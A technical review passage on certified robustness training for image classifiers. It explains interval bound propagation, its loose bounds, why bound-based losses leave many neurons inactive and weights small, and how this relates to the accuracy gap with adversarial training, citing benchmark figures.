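# Loss of effective capacity in networks trained with bound-based losses

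## Certified training, interval bounds and the accuracy gap

Certified training methods fit a neural network so that a computer can later prove how the network behaves when its input changes slightly. They respond to the problem of adversarial examples, which became widely known in the 2010s. These are images whose pixels have been changed too little for a person to notice, but enough to make an accurate classifier choose the wrong class. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, fits the network to altered images that an attack algorithm has found, and the resulting networks resist similar attacks well. Certified training instead minimizes an upper bound on the loss that any permitted change can cause. When the bound is low enough, no permitted change alters the classification, including changes that no known attack would find.

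Certified training produces networks with provable robustness, but they classify unaltered images much less accurately than adversarially trained networks of the same architecture. They also tend to have many inactive neurons, constrained weights and unusually exact bounds. One explanation for these facts is that training on bounds shrinks the network's effective capacity, the range of functions it reaches in practice, and this lowers its accuracy. Whether this is right depends on what the bounds are, how large the accuracy gap is, and which of several meanings "capacity" has.

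### ReLU networks and the worst-case loss

A feed-forward classifier passes its input x, here a list of pixel values, through a sequence of layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. (A convolution is a linear layer that reuses a small set of weights across the image.) A nonlinear function separates the linear layers. Most of this research uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

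A neuron is a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. It is on when the sum is positive and off otherwise. A neuron is stable for an input if it stays on, or stays off, under every permitted change to that input, and unstable otherwise. A dead neuron outputs zero on every input in the data. A neuron that is stably off for one image may be on for another, so it is not necessarily dead.

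In the work covered here, each coordinate of the input x may change by at most a fixed amount ε, the perturbation radius, so the permitted inputs form a box B(x) centred on x. For images, ε = 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to eight of its 255 steps.

Training minimizes a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For logits z and true class t it equals ln(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − zₜ)), with the sum running over the wrong classes i, and it is small when the true class leads by a wide margin. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal of robust training as a min-max problem over the network's parameters θ:

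min over θ of the average, over the data, of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(f(x′), t) ]

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, and finding it is the attacker's job. The outer minimum is the trainer's. The formulation has an attractive property, which is that a small worst-case loss is itself a guarantee: if the loss is small at the worst point of the box, it is small everywhere in the box. Unfortunately the inner maximum of a ReLU network is NP-hard to compute, so no known exact method avoids running times that can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Trainers therefore substitute an estimate, and they can err in either direction. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the choice as one inequality:

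lower bound ≤ worst-case loss ≤ upper bound

Adversarial training minimizes the left side and certified training the right.

### Attacks as a lower bound

Adversarial training usually finds its altered images with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the box, takes a small step along the sign of the gradient of the loss, moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge, and repeats. The final point lies inside the box, so the loss there cannot exceed the maximum over the box. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with seven PGD steps per image at a radius of 8/255. The network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% of test images altered by a 20-step attack.

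For a handful of test images, the same researchers restarted PGD from 100,000 random points each and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks find typical peaks in the loss, though the researchers granted that isolated, much higher peaks might exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. With ε = 0.1, 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts failed to make a small convolutional network misclassify a handwritten eight, but exhaustive search found a permitted perturbation that the network classified as a two.

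### Interval bound propagation

An upper bound must hold for every point in the box. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the method that takes the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. It starts with the input box, which has centre μ = x and radius r = ε in every coordinate, and uses two rules to propagate the box through the network.

For a linear layer, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. Absolute values are needed because each output is a weighted sum, which moves furthest from its centre when every input deviates by its full radius and all the weighted deviations have the same sign.

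Applying a ReLU separately to the lower bound μ − r and the upper bound μ + r gives the new bounds. The new centre is half their sum, and the new radius is half their difference.

Each rule gives the exact interval for a single neuron, provided that the incoming values really can fill their box. The trouble starts when the layers follow one another. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output,

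y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

at the input x = (1, 0) with ε = 0.5. The first input ranges over [0.5, 1.5] and the second over [−0.5, 0.5]. Both hidden neurons have centre 1 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so IBP gives each of them the interval [0, 2]. The ReLUs change nothing, because neither interval goes below zero. The output has weights 1 and −1, hence centre 1 − 1 = 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, and IBP returns [−2, 2].

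The true range is half as wide. Both neurons stay on throughout the box (each touches zero only at a corner), so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which runs from −1 to 1. For y to reach 2, the first neuron would have to equal 2 while the second equals 0, which requires x₂ = 1, well outside the box. IBP still allows this combination because after the first layer it keeps only one interval per neuron, which doesn't capture the fact that the neurons share inputs. As a result, the interval calculation counts x₁'s contribution to the radius twice, even though x₁ cancels in the true formula.

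The error matters when a classification depends on it. If the true class led its only rival by y + 1.5, the lead would never fall below 0.5 and the network would be robust at this input, but the IBP lower bound on the lead would be −0.5, which would not prove robustness. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which the wrong class always stays at least 0.3 below the right one but the IBP bound allows it to be 0.6 ahead. With other weights, IBP can be exact. The toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) in *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) has only one hidden neuron, so nothing can cancel, and with both inputs in [−1, 1] IBP returns the true range [0, 2]. The looseness of the bounds therefore depends on the weights, which training can change.

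Gowal and colleagues turn the bounds into a loss by building a vector of worst-case logits, which uses the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. This vector is at least as bad as the logits of any input in the box, though there may be no input that produces it exactly. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between the wrong logits and the true one, and it increases with each difference, so its value at the worst-case logits is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

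Bounding logits separately can add slack because it ignores how they depend on each other. Suppose two logits are h and h − 1, with h between 0 and 2. Their difference is always 1, but the separate bounds allow the first to be 0 while the second is 1, so the lower bound on the difference is −1. Gowal and colleagues therefore fold the subtraction into the last linear layer before computing its bounds, which gives the exact difference of 1 in this example.

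Minimizing this bound from the start of training works poorly. Gowal and colleagues instead minimize (1 − α) times the ordinary loss plus α times the IBP loss, gradually raising α from 0 to 1/2 and ε from 0 to its target. In their ablations, the gradual increase in ε was necessary. Computing the bounds takes little computation, about as much as two passes through the network. On a small network for handwritten digits, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with adversarial training, and two minutes with a competing method that used tighter bounds.

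Gowal and colleagues argued that training on the IBP bound works because the network adapts to it, even though the bound can be off by a factor of two in a network with two hidden neurons. In a toy problem, they plotted the IBP box around the true set of outputs, and the box was very loose at first and tightened during training. On CIFAR-10, they compared the error rates that IBP and a far slower, nearly exact solver could guarantee for the same network. At ε = 8/255, IBP guaranteed 68.44% and the solver 67.96%. At 2/255, the rates were 55.88% and 49.98%, so IBP missed about six points of provable robustness at that radius even in a network trained on its bound.

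### Proof after training

The bound used in the training loss need not be the one used in the final proof. A trainer can use IBP for speed, then check the finished network with a stronger verifier, a program that tries to prove, image by image, that no permitted change alters the class. Incomplete verifiers, such as IBP, compute bounds once and may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Complete verifiers always reach an answer given enough time. Most use branch and bound, which picks an unstable neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, computes tighter bounds in each, and keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Each split can double the number of cases, so the running time depends heavily on the number of unstable neurons.

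Standard accuracy is the share of clean test images that the network classifies correctly. Empirical accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that no permitted change to the image causes a misclassification. The true worst-case accuracy lies between certified and empirical accuracy. A wide gap between these two can mean that the attacks are weak, the verifier is weak or the network is hard to analyse.

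The choice of verifier affects certified accuracy far more for some networks than for others. For CTBench, Mao and colleagues checked CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 with IBP, with CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter linear bounds, and with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. On a network trained with IBP, the three certified 54.22%, 54.57% and 55.99% of test images. On a network trained with MTL-IBP, a loss that averages the adversarial and the IBP loss, they certified 0.62%, 23.31% and 64.41%. The second network has the higher certified accuracy under MN-BaB even though IBP certifies almost none of its images, so a network can be provably robust without having tight interval bounds.

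### The gap in numbers

The loss of accuracy is easiest to see in CTBench, which tunes each method, though not necessarily evenly, and evaluates them all with one code base and one verification procedure, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Its architecture, CNN7, has seven convolutional and linear layers and more than ten million parameters, and reaches 91.27% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with standard training. The table also includes two forms of adversarial training, PGD and the stronger EDAC.

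| Perturbation radius | Training method | Standard accuracy (%) | Empirical accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | ≈ 0 |
| 2/255 | EDAC | 89.18 | 72.42 | ≈ 0 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 78.71 | 35.93 | ≈ 0 |
| 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95 | 42.48 | ≈ 0 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
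| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

The zeros mean that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within the time limit, which is a small sample. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested PGD-trained CNN7 networks on 500 images, with at most 600 seconds for each, and certified 1.2% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 8/255. Neither result shows that these networks are fragile. The PGD network at 2/255 withstood AutoAttack, a strong standard suite of attacks, on 72.41% of the images. Its true worst-case accuracy may well be close to that, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time. For the IBP network, the empirical and certified figures differ by 0.11 points, so its true worst-case accuracy is known to within that margin.

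At the smaller radius, IBP's standard accuracy is about 21 points lower than that of PGD training, and its empirical accuracy is about 16 points lower. MTL-IBP narrows these gaps to about ten and five points. At 8/255, IBP loses 30 points of standard accuracy and MTL-IBP loses 24, but both match plain PGD training on empirical accuracy. They trail EDAC by six or seven points on that measure. At the larger radius, the clearest loss is therefore in standard accuracy, and the robustness comparison depends on the strength of the adversarial baseline.

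Little of this gap is due to chance. Over three random seeds at 8/255, Mao and colleagues report a standard accuracy of 48.74% for IBP and 53.72% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations of half a point or less. The certified accuracies, 34.99% and 35.23%, are too close to separate. The gap remained in 2026, when the best CNN7 that Melis and colleagues obtained at 8/255 reached 53.69% standard accuracy, almost twenty points below the adversarially trained network it learned from.

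On easier problems the gap nearly closes. On MNIST handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP reaches 99.18% standard accuracy, against 99.50% for standard training. The best certified accuracy in CTBench, 98.52%, is within half a percentage point of the best empirical accuracy from adversarial training. Mao and colleagues attribute this to sufficient model capacity. They may be right, but the result is equally consistent with MNIST at a small radius being easy for any method, and it is not enough to distinguish a shortage of capacity from any other obstacle that grows with difficulty.

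### Three meanings of capacity

In this literature, "capacity" can refer to the functions an architecture can represent, those it can represent with provable bounds, or those that training finds. Switching between these meanings in an argument about the accuracy gap leads to errors.

Representational capacity depends only on the architecture. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) calls it expressive capacity and describes it as the upper limit on the complexity of any model in a family. The paper's example is the family of polynomials ax² + bx + c, which can express quadratics and nothing more complicated. If fitting ends at a = 0, the result is a straight line, but the family's capacity has not changed.

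Robust classification needs more of this kind of capacity than ordinary classification does. A straight line that separates two sets of points may still cut through the boxes around them, and separating the boxes then takes a more complex boundary. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST at ε = 0.3 with a tiny convolutional network whose size they doubled repeatedly. The smallest versions learned an accurate classifier from clean images, but under PGD training they collapsed to predicting one fixed class. The adversarial loss fell as the network grew.

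Certifiable capacity means what networks can represent while a given bounding method still gives useful bounds. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proved that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded domain and any desired precision, some ReLU network approximates the function to that precision and has interval bounds equally close to the function's true range over any box. Interval bounds therefore do not inherently limit which continuous functions networks can approximate, but the theorem does not limit the size of the network or show that training would find it. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extended the result to other activation functions and showed that no efficient general procedure for constructing such networks exists.

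Effective capacity is the range of functions that training with a given loss reaches in practice, rather than the range the parameter count would allow. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) traces the concept to studies of how deep networks memorize their training data, and argues that the definition should include the data. *Building effective deep neural network architectures one feature at a time* (2017) makes the usual distinction that the choice and size of the model set its representational capacity, while the optimization algorithm and the regularization (any pressure toward simpler solutions) determine how much of that capacity is available. A bound-based loss acts as a severe form of regularization.

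Effective capacity is a property of a training procedure, whereas what Hu and colleagues call effective model complexity is a property of one trained network. A network can be simple because the procedure could not reach anything more complex, or because the data did not require it. Hu and colleagues note that the same model trained with the same optimizer ends up much less complex on linearly separable data than on a large photograph collection. Finding that certified networks are simple therefore does not yet show that something prevented them from being more complex.

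The CIFAR-10 figures rule out some explanations for IBP's lower accuracy. CNN7 reaches 88.67% standard accuracy under PGD training at 2/255, so a lack of representational capacity cannot explain why the same architecture reaches only 67.49% under IBP. CNN7 can also represent a better certifiable network than the one IBP finds, since the MTL-IBP network has the same layers and higher standard and certified accuracy. At least 11 points of the standard-accuracy shortfall at that radius therefore come from the loss and the training. These figures don't show whether any setting of CNN7's weights would be both as accurate as the PGD network and certifiably robust.

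The other evidence divides along the same lines. Counts of dead neurons, model utilization (the share of neurons that are active on a clean input), weight size and the tightness of the interval bounds all describe trained networks, so they are evidence about effective capacity, though each measures a product of training. Because a network with dead neurons computes exactly what a smaller network without them would on the data, one can also ask whether the smaller architecture has enough representational capacity for the task. Experiments that widen or deepen a network raise its representational capacity and test whether accuracy improves. Theorems about which functions interval analysis can bound concern certifiable capacity, and they are relevant to trained networks only if the networks they describe are of a realistic size and training can find them.

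## Dead and stable neurons

In a network trained with interval bound propagation, most neurons output zero on any given image. Switching neurons off tightens the interval bounds, and a neuron that is off on every training image receives no gradient that could switch it back on. The amount of capacity lost depends on whether the same neurons are off for every image, which most published counts do not show.

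### Why interval bounds favour inactive neurons

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum lies between l and u over the perturbation set. IBP passes on the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u), whose radius depends on where l and u lie relative to zero.

- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive throughout. It outputs exactly zero, the radius is zero, and later layers inherit no uncertainty from it.
- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active throughout. Its output equals its weighted sum, and the full radius (u − l)/2 passes on. The interval is correct, but IBP discards the fact that the output moves in step with the sum. This caused the double counting of x₁ in the worked example, where both neurons were active.
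- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The new interval is [0, u], with radius u/2, and IBP again discards the link between sum and output.

Changing the bias moves l and u together. Lowering the bias of an unstable neuron by a small amount d cuts its output radius by d/2, while a small change to the bias of a stable neuron, on or off, leaves its radius the same. Training to tighten the bounds therefore only pushes biases down, and the push stops when the neuron is off. Any upward push has to come from the need to tell the classes apart. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, say that IBP training drives neurons into the inactive state because inactive neurons have tighter bounds.

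This advantage of "off" over "on" is specific to interval bounds. Verifiers such as CROWN bound each neuron by linear functions of its input. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalization of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, explains that these bounds are exact for active and inactive neurons, so only unstable neurons add error.

The worked example shows how far the effect can go. Its network was y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x = (1, 0) and ε = 0.5. Lowering both hidden biases by the same amount gives:

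| Biases lowered by | Interval of each hidden sum | IBP interval for y | True range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| 1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 3 | [−3, −1] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |

The first step makes both neurons unstable and the bounds exact, and the true range stays as wide as before. Lowering the biases by 3 switches both neurons off, so the function becomes constant and its exact bounds shrink to a single point. Both neurons are also dead outside this box on any data with inputs between 0 and 1, such as pixel values, because neither sum can exceed 2 − 3 = −1. If the true class leads its rival by y + 1.5, the lead is now always 1.5, and IBP certifies a network that puts every such input in the same class.

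The classification loss penalizes such a collapse, but gradient descent cannot easily reverse it. The gradient of a neuron's weights is multiplied by the slope of the ReLU, which is zero wherever the sum is negative. In IBP training, a neuron that is off on the clean image can still receive a gradient through its upper bound u if u is above zero. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that once u falls below zero, neither the ordinary loss nor the IBP loss sends a gradient through the neuron. If this happens for every training image, the neuron's weights stop changing, and if a whole layer dies, training stops. *Training Thinner and Deeper Neural Networks* (Riera, Rey and colleagues, 2022) notes that a dead neuron can recover only if the layers before it change enough to make its sum positive again.

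### Dead, inactive, stable and unstable

With ε = 0.1, the neuron ReLU(x − 0.5) is inactive on the clean input and stable at x = 0.2, because its sum ranges over [−0.4, −0.2]. At x = 0.45 the sum is −0.05 but ranges over [−0.15, 0.05], so the neuron is inactive on the clean input and unstable. At x = 0.9 it is active and stable, so it is not dead on data that include 0.9. If the data contained only 0.2 and 0.45, the neuron would be dead, although still unstable at 0.45.

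Whether a neuron is dead depends on the whole dataset. The other three properties are defined for a neuron at one input, so researchers average them over images, and the average does not determine how many neurons are dead. For example, if ten images each activate a different tenth of the neurons, an average of 90% are inactive per image but none are dead. If all ten images activate the same tenth, the average is still 90%, but 90% of the neurons are dead.

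The literature blurs the distinction between dead and stable neurons. Lyu and colleagues call a neuron "dead" when its upper bound is at or below zero for one image, and Shi and colleagues use "inactive" and "dead" interchangeably for the same condition. Here, *stably off* refers to such a neuron, and *stably on* refers to one whose lower bound for the image is at or above zero.

A network can be nonlinear even if all its neurons are stable around every input. For example, if the data contain only 0.2 and 0.9, ReLU(x − 0.5) is stable around both inputs, but it is off around 0.2 and on around 0.9. Stability makes the network linear inside the box around each input, but the linear function can differ between boxes. Riera and colleagues call a neuron linear if it is active on every training input. Under the stricter condition that every neuron is either linear in this sense or dead, the network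 reduces to one linear function on the training data.

### Training for stability to speed up proofs

Researchers first became interested in stable neurons because they shorten verification. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains that each neuron that becomes stable halves the worst-case number of cases for branch and bound.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, reasoned that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, would probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. They kept adversarial training and added a penalty for every neuron:

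−tanh(1 + u·l)

The product u·l is positive when both bounds have the same sign and negative when the neuron is unstable, so the penalty falls as neurons become stable. Swapping the active and inactive states leaves the product unchanged, so the penalty, unlike the IBP radius, does not inherently favor inactive neurons.

The bounds l and u came from interval arithmetic, which overestimates instability. In the third layer of the researchers' MNIST networks, the plain version overestimated the number of unstable neurons by 128.5%. For smaller networks, they used a refined version that cancels shared terms across always-active neurons, which reduced the overestimate to below 36.8%.

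On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a strong penalty cut the number of unstable neurons to 16% of its unpenalized level. Verification ran 65 times faster, and test accuracy fell by one percentage point. Milder penalties lowered accuracy by less than half a point and still made verification 4 to 13 times faster. Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from 50.69% to 40.45% on clean images and from 31.28% to 26.78% under PGD. Certified accuracy rose from 7.09% to 20.27% even though the network had become somewhat less robust to attack, because the verifier finished within its 120-second limit on many more images. Xiao and colleagues warned that too heavy a penalty can reduce the model's capacity, and they suggested that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons. These networks had only two small convolutional layers and 100 hidden units, so they had less spare capacity than the CNN7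 of later work.

The same researchers also tested how many ReLUs they could remove from an MNIST network. They counted how many training images activated each ReLU, then replaced ReLUs active on less than 10% of the images with zero and those inactive on less than 10% with the identity function. On this easy task, standard accuracy fell only from 98.99% to 98.94%, and certified accuracy rose from 89.13% to 91.58%.

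The approach is still used to make networks easier to analyse, although Shi and colleagues cite a finding that the penalty does not improve certified training. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) introduces the loss 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²), where s = u/(u − l) is the slope of an unstable neuron's linear upper bound. This loss is smallest when u is close to zero, so, unlike the penalty of Xiao and colleagues, it pushes unstable neurons towards "off". *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) builds differentiable penalties directly from IBP bounds.

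### Neuron states under IBP training

Lyu and colleagues came across inactive neurons while studying why CROWN, which gives much tighter bounds than IBP on ordinary networks, often gave looser ones on networks trained with IBP. They traced this to how CROWN chooses its linear bounds, and proved that with a better choice its bounds are always at least as tight as IBP's. But the gain was tiny. On an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, IBP certified 29.90% of 100 test images, and the tightest of the linear methods they ran certified 30.02%.

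Averaged over 100 test images, most neurons in each layer of an IBP-trained network were stably off. For such a neuron, the linear and interval bounds are the same, so a better bounding method can't improve them. In a normally trained network, more than 95% of the neurons were unstable. That figure probably overstates the contrast, because a neuron counts as unstable whenever the computed bounds fail to prove it stable, and bounds are loosest on networks that weren't trained to tighten them. Lyu and colleagues argued that having so many neurons output zero limits what the network can represent, but their count is an average per image, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons are off each time.

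Shi and colleagues measured the imbalance on CNN7 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Without batch normalization, 90.6% of the neurons were stably off, 7.4% were stably on, and about 2% were unstable. The proportion of inactive neurons was higher with a shorter warmup, the phase in which ε grows to its target. This fits the mechanism, because early in training the bounds are wide and most neurons are unstable, so lowering a bias helps reduce the loss. When ε grows faster, the network has less time to learn useful features before the bound term dominates the loss.

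### Instability and utilization across methods

For CTBench, Mao and colleagues compared neuron states across training methods and estimated the share of unstable neurons by sampling. They drew 50 perturbations per image and counted the neurons that changed state. To draw a perturbation, they sampled each coordinate from a normal distribution, clipped it to [−1, 1] and multiplied it by ε. Clipping puts about a third of the coordinates exactly on the edge of the perturbation box, where changes of state are most likely. The count can miss neurons that switch only at unsampled points, so it is a lower bound on the true share, whereas a count based on IBP is an upper bound.

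On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the IBP-trained network had about a third as many unstable neurons as the network trained with EDAC, the stronger form of adversarial training. Both networks were trained at a radius of 0.2, a common way to reduce overfitting in this setting. Adversarial training produced far fewer unstable neurons than standard training. Robust training in general therefore makes neurons more stable, and bound-based losses increase this effect.

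For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two counts put the share of unstable neurons between 0.97% and 1.26% in the IBP-trained network and between 1.53% and 3.42% in the MTL-IBP network. The MTL-IBP network's standard accuracy is about 11 percentage points higher, and at least 96.5% of its neurons are still stable around a typical image. A network can therefore have a very high share of stable neurons and still be considerably more accurate than one trained with IBP. The small difference in unstable neurons can still affect verification time.

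Mao and colleagues also measured model utilization, the share of neurons active on the clean input. Standard training gives 42.99% on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10, so more than half of the neurons are inactive on a typical image even without a robustness objective. A low figure for a certified network is better compared with this baseline than with 100%.

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP and TAPS switched off more neurons than IBP but were more accurate, so having more active neurons does not always make a network better. TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and a PGD attack to the rest. Over three random seeds, average standard accuracy was 98.86% for IBP, 99.16% for MTL-IBP and 99.20% for TAPS. Certified accuracy was 98.25%, 98.31% and 98.50%, where only TAPS is clearly ahead. The L1 penalty on the weights, which can also switch off neurons, does not explain the pattern, because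 it was five times as strong for MTL-IBP as for IBP but only half as strong for TAPS.

At ε = 0.3, however, the newer certified methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, kept more neurons active, while IBP did not. EDAC also kept more neurons active, and it reached higher empirical accuracy than PGD training. Mao and colleagues concluded that being able to keep as many neurons active as the task needs could be crucial to robustness. But the accuracy differences behind this idea are small. Standard accuracy was 0.2 points higher with MTL-IBP than with IBP and only 0.03 points higher with TAPS, and the differences in certified accuracy among the three methods were within the variation between seeds.

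On CIFAR-10, the adversarial methods kept more neurons active at the larger radius, as they did on MNIST, but no certified method did. Mao and colleagues took this as a sign that certified training has not solved the utilization problem. They also reported no consistent pattern in utilization across datasets, and in some settings certified training activated more neurons than adversarial training. Utilization is thus a weak guide to accuracy when comparing methods, and determining whether inactivity generally reduces accuracy requires another kind of evidence.

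### Batch normalization and balanced neuron states

Several remedies act directly on the neurons. The simplest is batch normalization, a layer that subtracts the mean of each neuron's weighted sum over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Because the normalized sums average zero, every neuron whose sum varies is active on at least some images before the learned shift. Certified training computes the mean and standard deviation from the clean images and applies the same transformation to the bounds.

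Earlier work on IBP used batch normalization in only some layers. Shi and colleagues added it after every convolution and after the hidden fully connected layer. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the standard accuracy of plain IBP training from 42.92% to 46.20% and its certified accuracy from 30.57% to 32.99%. Normalizing only the convolutions had almost no effect, so the gain depended on normalizing the fully connected layer as well.

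In the full method, which also includes a special initialization and two warmup penalties, batch normalization reduced the share of stably-off neurons from 90.6% to 75.9% and raised the share of stably-on neurons from 7.4% to 21.3%. Subtracting the mean without rescaling left 84.7% of the neurons off, and rescaling without subtracting the mean left 80.4% off. Accuracy improved as the on and off shares became more balanced. However, batch normalization also helps networks trained without bounds, so some of the improvement may have come from something other than the neuron states.

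One of the two warmup penalties balances the neuron states explicitly. For each neuron it takes the centre c of the interval [l, u]. In each layer it computes the ratio

q = (sum of c over stably-on neurons) / −(sum of c over stably-off neurons)

and adds a penalty whenever the smaller of q and 1/q falls below 0.5. It treats the two groups' contributions to the variance of the centres in the same way. If the active neurons sum to 2 and the inactive ones to −10, then q = 0.2 and the penalty applies. If they sum to 6 and −10, it does not. The penalty balances the contributions of the two groups and not their sizes, so a few strongly active neurons can offset many weakly inactive ones. This may be why three quarters of the neurons remain off in the finished network. Its weight shrinks to zero as ε reaches its target, and the final phase of training uses the IBP loss alone.

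In the 160-epoch schedule, adding this penalty to an otherwise complete method raised standard accuracy from 46.92% to 48.28% and certified accuracy from 33.26% to 34.42%. These gains are larger than the variation between repeated runs. In a 70-epoch schedule with a shorter warmup, the gains were only 0.1 and 0.15 points, well within that variation. The small gains are surprising because a short warmup makes the imbalance worse.

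### A second flat region

Lyu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a parameterized ramp function, ParamRamp, which rises like a ReLU up to a point r and is flat beyond it. Training adjusts r separately for each neuron. A ReLU neuron can pass on zero radius only by outputting zero, but a ParamRamp neuron can also do so when its whole interval lies above r, because it then outputs the constant r. A neuron can therefore output 0 for some images and r for others, and so carry information about the class without widening the bounds. ParamRamp can also have a small slope in the flat regions, which lets gradients through.

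In a ParamRamp network trained with IBP on CIFAR-10, many neurons were still in the activation's left flat region, but a considerable number were in the right one. Lyu and colleagues compared the activations on the same architecture. A leaky ReLU is a ReLU with a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs. The ParamRamp version shown here starts with the same slope in both flat regions and reduces it to zero during training. Certified accuracy is the accuracy that IBP can prove.

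| CIFAR-10 radius | Activation | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | ReLU | 60.78 | 44.81 |
| 2/255 | Leaky ReLU | 67.70 | 47.98 |
| 2/255 | ParamRamp | 65.83 | 52.16 |
| 8/255 | ReLU | 41.57 | 29.19 |
| 8/255 | Leaky ReLU | 44.84 | 30.95 |
| 8/255 | ParamRamp | 44.72 | 32.74 |

Most of the improvement in standard accuracy comes from the leak, which keeps gradients flowing, and leaky ReLU has slightly higher standard accuracy than ParamRamp. The second flat region mainly improves certified accuracy. The ReLU figures come from earlier publications, not new runs, which weakens the comparison with ReLU. In training with CROWN-IBP at 2/255 instead, replacing ReLU with ParamRamp raised standard and certified accuracy by only 0.3 points each.

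Later work mostly kept the ReLU. With batch normalization, their initialization and the warmup penalties, Shi and colleagues certified 34.97% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 in their best run of 160 epochs. The best ParamRamp network had certified 34.92% after 3,200 epochs, with a different architecture and a tighter verifier. CTBench uses all of Shi and colleagues' remedies in every certified method it evaluates, including its IBP baseline. Together, the remedies raised standard accuracy at 8/255 by 5.4 points over the unnormalized network, and the 30-point gap to PGD training remains even with them.

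## Small weights

Training can also tighten interval bounds by shrinking the weights, because IBP multiplies each radius by the absolute values of the weights. A small weight norm alone is weak evidence that certified training leaves capacity unused, because rescaling a network's weights need not change any of its decisions. Several researchers have nonetheless taken small norms as a sign of unused capacity. Weights that are exactly zero are better evidence, although robustness can require some zero weights.

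### How radii grow from layer to layer

A linear layer turns a vector of radii r into |W|r, and a ReLU never increases a radius. After L layers, the output radii are therefore at most

|W_L| ··· |W₂| |W₁| r₀,

where r₀ contains ε in every coordinate. Mao and colleagues proved that this is exactly the IBP radius of a deep linear network, which has no ReLUs. It is also exact for a ReLU network whose neurons all stay on throughout the box.

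A layer can multiply the largest radius by at most its ℓ∞ induced norm, which is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W. In the worked example, the absolute weights in every row sum to 2, so the radius grows from 0.5 to 1 to 2. Small changes to the weights also compound across layers. In a seven-layer network whose neurons stay on, reducing every weight by 10% more than halves the output radius, since 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

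As a single weight grows in size, the output radius rises at a rate equal to the radius entering that weight multiplied by the total absolute weight of the paths from there to the output. A bound-based loss therefore penalizes some weights much more than others, depending on their position in the network, whereas an ordinary ℓ1 penalty (the sum of all absolute weights) penalizes them all at the same rate.

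Smaller weights also shrink the margin between the classes. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by c > 0 multiplies every output by c, so the margin and the radius scale by the same factor. Whether smaller weights help depends on whether the margin or the radius is larger.

### When smaller weights lower the loss

Take a problem with two classes. Let m be the clean margin, the lead of the true class on the unaltered image, and let r be the radius of the interval for that lead. If the interval is centred on m, which holds when no neuron is unstable, the worst-case lead is m − r. Multiplying the output layer by c gives the loss

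ln(1 + exp(−c(m − r))).

| Weight scale c | Loss if m = 1, r = 2 (not certified) | Loss if m = 2, r = 1 (certified) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
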